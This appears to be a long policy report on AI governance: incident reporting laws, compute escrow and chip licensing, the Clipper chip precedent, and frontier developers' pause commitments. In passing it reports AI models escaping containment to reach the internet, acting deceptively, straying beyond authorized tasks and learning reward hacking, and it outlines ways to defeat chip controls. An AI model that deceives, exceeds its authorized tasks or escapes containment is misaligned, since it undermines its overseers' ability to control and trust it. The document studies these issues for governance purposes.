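California and the EU already require AI developers to report incidents, and similar laws will take effect in two more states in January 2027. But the best-known loss of control over an AI system so far fell outside California's requirement, and other companies learned about it through a voluntary announcement. The EU did receive a report, but there is no public evidence that the report changed any other developer's behavior.

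Cost explains little of this. A report under SB 53 needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The law does not require the expensive monitoring of agents needed to notice incidents. An error in the theory is also a poor explanation for the narrow definition, because the reaction to OpenAI's announcement suggests that sharing incidents works. Weak political demand before the accident is a better explanation. Lawmakers in both California and New York had a broader definition available and gave it up while negotiating bills that governors would sign.

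Demand for mandatory reporting has risen since July, so it may still be adopted, though late. The new federal definition of a near miss is a step toward that, but reporting would also have to be a legal duty. California's first annual summary, which state law requires from January 2027, will be an early test. If the state counts only events that meet its threshold, the summary could show few or no incidents, even though AI agents hacked several companies that year.

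## Compute escrow and controls built into chips

Controls on compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models) would act earlier than incident reports, which reach a government only after a developer has noticed a failure and disclosed it. They would also depend less on what the developer reports. In a compute escrow, a third party or the chip itself releases compute only when agreed conditions are met.

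"Compute escrow" is a loose term for several related ideas, and nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for AI under that name. The nearest match, *Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (2024), is about running calculations on personal data through a trusted intermediary. Proposals for AI use names such as "on-chip governance", "offline licensing" and "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

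### Why compute looks governable

Chips are much harder to copy than algorithms or trained models, which anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing. In 2024, 19 researchers argued that governments can detect large stocks of AI chips, measure them and deny them to particular users, and that very few companies make the chips. LCFI's *What role can compute play in AI governance*, a summary from a Cambridge research center, quotes their view that these properties are "unique among the various inputs to AI capabilities". Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on those advanced chips.

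Large training runs are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's incident reporting law, would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw some 40 megawatts. The run would need fewer chips if they were newer, but it would still need a large data center.

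### From cloud custody to training records

The simplest form of escrow needs no new hardware. A cloud company could reserve a cluster for a developer and release it in stages, say 10²⁵ operations at a time, each after an independent evaluator has approved the latest test results. This works only if the developer rents its chips from a company with no stake in the outcome. But Google trains on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers they rent chips to.

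Controls built into chips would cover companies that own their hardware. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed such controls in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. They argued that export controls work poorly alone because, to be effective, they have to be so broad that they hurt American companies and push buyers toward other suppliers. If a chip needs a regularly renewed license to keep running, the issuer can let the license lapse when it learns that an unauthorized user has the chip.

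RAND researchers studied the same idea in 2024 under the name "offline licensing". They also examined a "fixed set" design, in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a small, preset group of other chips. This would not affect most business uses but would make it hard to join thousands of chips into one training cluster.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would enforce a wider range of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea as part of a series commissioned by ARIA, the British research agency. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip, check what it is doing and block work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) gives examples of rules: a large computation might need a valid license, a large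 training run might have to include standard safety tests, and model weights might have to be encrypted before they leave the chip.

An early memo on the idea, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody have a technically viable way around the check, even with sophisticated physical tools, and that several parties share in deciding the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider versions including new chips, equipment added to existing chips, and changes to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

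Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes verification instead of a lock. It works as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps detailed records of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer which run produced them. They can check the answer by repeating a short stretch of the training and comparing the results.
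4. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small number of chips at random. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and a forbidden run uses 30,000 of them. Each randomly chosen chip has a 3 percent chance of having taken part, so checking 100 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did. But this holds only if the forbidden run used registered chips, and the inspectors may find it only after the training is over.

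### A license for a fixed number of operations

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A license for 10²¹ operations on one chip would last about 29 days.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. It also installs a public key, with which the chip can check the key holder's signature but not forge it.
2. When its allowance runs low, the chip produces a signed request with its serial number, its operation count and a random number.
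3. The key holder checks whether the developer has met the conditions, such as passing an outside safety test. If so, the key holder signs a license for that chip, that request and 10²¹ more operations.
4. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. At zero, it refuses large calculations until a new license arrives.

The developer can carry the license to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. One round of licenses for all the chips allows 10²⁵ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need ten rounds. The key holder could stop the run at any renewal.

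| | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Key holder | Refuse the next license | Take back operations already licensed, or see the model and the data |
| Developer | Spend the allowance on any work, including dangerous training | Use a license twice or on another chip, without breaking the chip's security |
| Inspector | Compare the signed counts with the licenses issued | Tell from the counts whether the chips trained one large model or answered customers' questions |

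If the key holder learns of a dangerous test result the day after renewing the chips' licenses, the chips can keep running for four weeks. Daily licenses would shorten this to a day, but the key holder would have to issue 10,000 every day, and a two-day failure of its systems would shut down the developer's business.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions chips that would require cryptographic approval from several parties rather than a single key holder. If the United States and China both had to sign every license, either could stop the chips by refusing, but neither could authorize their use alone. If any two of three key holders could sign a license, no single holder could stop the chips or authorize their use.

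### What governments and Nvidia have adopted

The United States began with reporting requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. A detailed rule for quarterly reports was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some state laws still use the 10²⁶ threshold.

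In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule, which appears to remain a proposal.

In November 2026, the department addressed a related problem with new rules meant to stop restricted users from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This license is a permit for the sale and isn't needed to run the chips.

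Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would control chips after they leave the country. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered exports to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would meet this requirement. The definition does not require the inspections to be random, so an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could hide the evidence. Random inspection is also central to Shavit's scheme.

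The act was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve attaching the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A companion measure would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

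One way to comply would be to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away, in less than 17 milliseconds. Delaying its answers would only make it seem farther away. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in a machine in Singapore, which would answer in the chip's place.

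Nvidia already has a tool for locating chips. Fleet Intelligence, free software for monitoring data centers, was introduced in 2025 and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to companies that refuse. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. Timing signals can't show who is using a chip, so they would not reveal a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

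Some chips already use location tracking, and it may soon be required on many more. It is at most one part of compute escrow, because it does not stop a chip from running or check whether the model being trained is safe. The more ambitious designs are still proposals, and no major chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that needs an outside key holder's permission to keep running.

### Backdoors and kill switches

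Nvidia's support for tracking is recent. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking but gave no technical evidence that such a feature existed. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. If they succeeded, they could shut down hospitals or other infrastructure. Reber did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

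Fleet Intelligence began as that kind of software. Making it a condition of purchase weakens the distinction, though Nvidia has not announced any power to turn chips off through it.

The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. The later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

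The change followed news reports in November 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a tech executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy, and whose former employer was under investigation for smuggling chips into China. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that the allegations would help three chip bills. Nvidia announced its new requirement three days before Huang testified in the Senate, where he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

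China's regulator has not made it easier for Nvidia to sell chips there. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips to China under US licenses and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's post compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, the closest precedent for compute escrow. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced this chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for encrypting telephone calls. Callers would get strong encryption, and the police could still listen with legal authorization:

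1. Every chip had its own permanent key. The government split the key into two parts and gave them to two agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury Department. One part was useless without the other.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit access field with its serial number, the temporary key in encrypted form and a 16-bit checksum.
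3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right, so callers could not simply leave the field out.
4. Police who had authorization to tap the call would read the serial number, obtain both parts of the permanent key and use them to recover the temporary key.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the third step. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could generate access fields at random and test them on a Clipper device until one passed. Each test took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's prototype, so finding one that passed took about 42 minutes on average. The other telephone would then accept the call, but the police would recover a meaningless key.

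The designers could have made guessing impractical with a longer checksum. At the same speed, guessing a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years. Blaze also described a simpler trick for two callers who both wanted to avoid escrow, and a longer checksum would not have prevented it.

Better engineering would probably not have saved the Clipper chip, because hardly anyone wanted it. Private companies did not have to use it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and people could download free encryption software without escrow. The government bought most of the Clipper telephones AT&T sold. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

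Under compute escrow, a license would only let the key holder stop a machine, whereas the Clipper chip gave the state a way to read private conversations. Buyers also have fewer alternatives, because a competitive AI chip is far harder to build than encryption software. A government that controlled the supply could make licensed chips the only ones on sale. As with Clipper, though, buyers abroad could still turn to other products. China can buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and each new restriction gives it another reason to do so.

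### Why chips do not yet ask for permission

The engineering is unfinished. The owner of a licensed chip has physical access to it and may spend months attacking it with laboratory equipment, whereas a content filter runs on the developer's own computers. The 2024 interim report on flexible guarantees expresses confidence that some version is feasible but calls for more research into making one secure enough. The features that an international treaty would need most, such as reliable counting of operations on the chip, are among the least mature.

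*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes resisting physical attacks by building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, with every block checking for a current license. If the blocks fail independently, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of disabling any one block without ruining the chip would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of disabling 1,000 of them. But a design mistake shared by all the blocks would defeat the whole system, just as one short checksum defeated every Clipper chip.

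Buyers would also have to trust the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique adequately protects a chip from sabotage between design and production, and recommends combining several. A Chinese inspector would want proof that an American-designed control has no backdoor, and an American inspector would want proof that a Chinese-made chip contains the control.

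Supporters reply that many of these security features already exist in weaker forms, and that governments can introduce them gradually. A lock that takes smugglers a year to break would still help enforce export controls, even if it could not support a treaty between rival states. This is a good argument for trying licenses on some exports now, but it does not help much with rules for frontier training, where a single evasion by a well-funded state could matter.

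The risk of losing sales better explains why chipmakers have not tried. A license would not benefit most customers and would expose them to outages, political disputes and theft of the signing key. Nvidia would lose sales to rivals without locks, so *L* in the inequality from the first section would be large even if the hardware were cheap. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that even a proposal in Washington can reduce trust in an American company.

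Other companies already sell computers with locked capacity. IBM, for example, has long shipped mainframes with spare processors that customers pay to activate. IBM earns money from the lock, and customers know in advance what will unlock the processors.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could make it easier for buyers to comply with export controls, because they could prove that nobody had diverted their chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller, told Martin that the new export rules were slowing down honest customers in Malaysia. He said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get their purchases approved, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

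The demand explanation applies here. The tracking tool was free and had existed for about a year, but Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds only when Congress was about to act. By then Nvidia also had less to lose, since it no longer expected revenue from China. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, but missing technology did not cause the delay.

Distrust of the key holder is harder to fix with incentives. If Washington holds the key, other governments have to accept that it could switch off their hospitals, banks and laboratories in a dispute. Splitting the key among several states would limit this power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say flexible guarantees have their most distinctive advantages in international agreements. But cryptography can enforce such an agreement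 only after the states have settled who holds the keys, how many signatures a license needs and what happens if a key holder refuses in bad faith.

More efficient training makes fixed compute thresholds less reliable, even in theory. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not count toward the training total.

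Supporters answer that regulators can lower the threshold, and that whoever has the most compute will probably still produce the most capable models, because large developers benefit from better methods too. This argument holds if the aim is to identify the most capable models, but not if it is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. Each reduction in the threshold would also extend licensing to more universities and ordinary businesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies on tracked chips and compute limits, tries to address the problem by also banning research that would make dangerous training cheaper. It concedes that new methods would weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

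Chipmakers have little reason to finish developing controls that no government requires, and governments are reluctant to sign an agreement they cannot reliably verify. Either side could end this deadlock by moving first. A state could pay for the hardware before there is a treaty, as ARIA did when it funded the early research, or developers could promise restraint before anyone can check whether they comply.

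## Promises to pause development

Several frontier developers have promised in their published safety frameworks that if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability and the matching safeguards are not ready, they will pause development until they are.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and credited the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, with originating the approach (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

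Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It worked as follows:

1. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure combines computing power with improvements in training methods.
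2. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
3. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would resume only once the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

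The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, four times as much compute but still well short of 600. In practice, this buffer between warning and danger was hard to establish. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its online version history that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish it (Anthropic, 2026).

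A company gives up almost nothing on the day it makes a promise like this. The promise requires no law or agreement with rivals, and people who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. In the inequality from the first section, *C* and *L* are near zero at the start, so even a small reward *D* is enough to justify making the promise. Both become large when the company has to stop, by which time it may have more customers and closer rivals who could take them. Anthropic foresaw part of this problem and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

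### From one company to sixteen

Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

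OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) is one of the progress reports that followed. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. California's SB 53 then made publishing a framework compulsory for large developers, but it lets them decide whether to include a promise to pause development.

Governments were losing interest in promises to pause. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the Paris summit focused on economic opportunity and how Britain and the United States declined to sign its closing statement. A company that reached its threshold for pausing could therefore expect little government help in getting its rivals to pause too.

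### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that drops its commitment to pause development even if its rivals continue. The two versions differ most clearly in how they treat a reckless competitor.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | If rivals go ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models | No change, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe |
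| May 2025 | "we will pause training" until the required security is in place | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| February 2026 | If it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not | No promise to stop |

A footnote in the 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ruled out the argument that a dangerous model is acceptable because others already exist. A footnote in the 2025 version allowed that argument in one case. If a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might relax its own rules, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

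Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise to pause, it requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. An April 2026 update added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

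In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
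- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

The old policy also helped produce safeguards. Anthropic developed its content filters partly to meet the ASL-3 standard, and put that standard into effect in May 2025 without having to pause development. A conditional commitment should normally work this way, because the threat of a pause gives the company a reason to have its safeguards ready.

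Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. If Anthropic could not keep such a promise, other companies may see little reason to make one. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers also cite the February decision. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include people who want AI to develop faster, so they do not all object to the same thing.

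Every version of the policy let the board approve amendments, so Anthropic did not break its own rules by changing them. But a promise offers little protection if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". The 2025 footnote already gave it a way out of that situation, so competition alone does not explain why it rewrote the whole policy. The lack of achievable safeguards is a better explanation. Without a rewrite, Anthropic might have faced a pause that it could not end by itself.

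The new conditions are also hard to meet. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is safe. It will rarely have either in a tight race between companies that keep their methods secret.

### The stops that did happen

OpenAI, which had promised less prominently, stopped work several times in the second half of 2026.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What decided it |
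|---|---|---|---|
| Some work on the Astra model, from August 7 | Tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Until each activity met new security rules | A prior rule |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face breach, together with Astra's test results | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | Mainly a fresh incident |
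| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | September 20 to October 1 | A fresh incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Internal standards |

The August 7 pause is the clearest case of a conditional commitment working as written. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reached the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and was pausing internal activities that did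 not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI had the same kind of ambiguous evidence that Anthropic had complained about, and acted as if Astra had crossed the threshold.

The wider August pause went beyond that rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools, and that it used the two weeks to extend the monitoring and attack its own defenses. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

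Rivals did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before the announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI may have had reasons to pause alone. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. If so, keeping its staff was part of the reward *D*. OpenAI also lost little ground to rivals, because a two-week pause is short and it had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

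The September pause followed another failure of containment, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates to September 20. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described training with no live internet access and a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

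The shelved release is harder to classify. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, and OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards. OpenAI began demanding stronger evidence of alignment in August, so the standard probably existed before the model failed it. But the standard was internal, so outsiders could not have used a published threshold to predict that OpenAI would withhold the model.

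These stops show that a frontier developer can halt expensive work without waiting for its rivals. But they lasted days or weeks, and ended when OpenAI had repaired its own systems. A developer that did not know how to make a model safe might have to stop for months or years.

### A race between two companies

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summarized the companies' position that a slowdown may be necessary, but that any one of them would lose too much by slowing down alone. The table below gives invented payoffs for two companies, A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell.

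| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause, but a company that pauses alone gets nothing. If A expects B to pause, A prefers to pause too, since 4 is more than 3. If A expects B to continue, A prefers to continue, since 2 is more than 0. So both outcomes are stable, and everything depends on trust. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B pauses. Pausing is worth 4*q* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A pauses only if

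*q* > 2/3

A joint pause is harder to achieve with more companies. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise to pause, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. If one defector is enough to spoil the pause, the company continues development, even though every company wants a joint pause and each is fairly trustworthy.

This game would become a true prisoner's dilemma if continuing while the other company pauses were worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market. Each company would then do better by continuing whatever the other does, so trust would no longer help. An agreement to pause would need a penalty for breaking it. If detection were certain, a fine of 2 would lower the 5 to 3 and restore the first game.

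It is unclear whether developers would pause if their competitors did. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). But a company that intended to continue regardless could make the same offer, because it would not have to act on it while nobody can verify a pause.

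### OpenAI's shared limits and the trouble with perplexity

Calls for a joint slowdown multiplied during 2026. In June, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui expected consensus to be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

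On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. The Next Web reported that developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. This is the conditional commitment of 2023, but with a threshold shared by the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

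Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that takes little computation and falls fairly smoothly as models grow.

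Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

The first objection stems from a change in how models are trained. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute with cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. At that time, most of a model's ability came from learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning now teaches models to plan, use tools and finish long tasks, and can do so without making them better at predicting an ordinary web page. Two models with the same perplexity may therefore differ greatly in how well they can hack a computer.

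Gaming is a particular problem because developers would want a bad score. Suppose a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/4. Its developer could average its predictions with random guesses among 100,000 words. The correct word's probability would fall to about 1/8 and the perplexity would double to 8, but the model would still rank the words in the same order. Removing the random guesses would restore the original model. An inspector could catch this crude trick by examining the model, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

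The most serious objection may be that a limit on text prediction would push developers toward reinforcement learning. Models learn reward hacking in this kind of training, which is also the kind OpenAI paused in August. If the limit left reinforcement learning unrestricted, models could become more dangerous at the same text-prediction score. A set of tests covering computer hacking, biology and AI research would avoid some of these problems but bring back the ambiguity that Anthropic found in its own thresholds.

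### Will, measurement, verification and the law

Companies' willingness to pause is hard to judge from statements. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. The 2026 statements are stronger evidence because they come from the companies' own leaders, and OpenAI has shown that it will make some sacrifice. But when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not slow down in response. Anthropic had promised to match only a verified pause by all developers near the frontier, so it did not break its promise, but its response does not suggest that it was eager to pause.

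The companies need a measure to tell when a pause should begin or end. Even if they agree on one, *q* stays too low without verification. Short pauses need less of both, because a company that is deceived for two weeks loses little. Verification is probably the larger obstacle to a long pause. A rough threshold can still be useful if everyone errs on the side of caution, as OpenAI did with Astra, but a company that stops for a year needs to know that its rivals are not training in secret. The chip-based methods that could help verify this are unfinished.

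Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pause and notify other developers, which would then stop work on similar models. They would all resume once the problem has been investigated and safety thresholds are met.

American antitrust law may forbid the effective versions of this scheme. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their reasons. Felstead compares three designs. Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, because they have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between. The features that would make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, would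 also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Safety might not be an accepted defense in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company that lost would owe three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue even if the federal government chose not to. Felstead still opposes a general exemption for AI companies, because they could also use a pause as cover for ordinary collusion.

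Antitrust law gives cautious lawyers good reason to advise against signing a pause agreement, but it does not explain why the companies have no agreed standard or means of inspection. Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because they would then be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop. The law could also provide for inspectors and fines, but it would not bind developers in China, and Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause require companies in several countries to take part.

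## What predicted adoption of safety measures in other fields

Hospitals, carmakers and software companies have had decades to accept or resist safety measures. We can use their records to test general theories of adoption, including theories about when governments pass the kind of law that a joint pause would need.

### Two theories of adoption

The best-known theory comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew together research on how new practices spread, such as the planting of hybrid corn in Iowa. According to Rogers, an innovation spreads faster if it has these attributes:

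- relative advantage, meaning that adopters think it is better than what they already use
- compatibility with their habits, values and equipment
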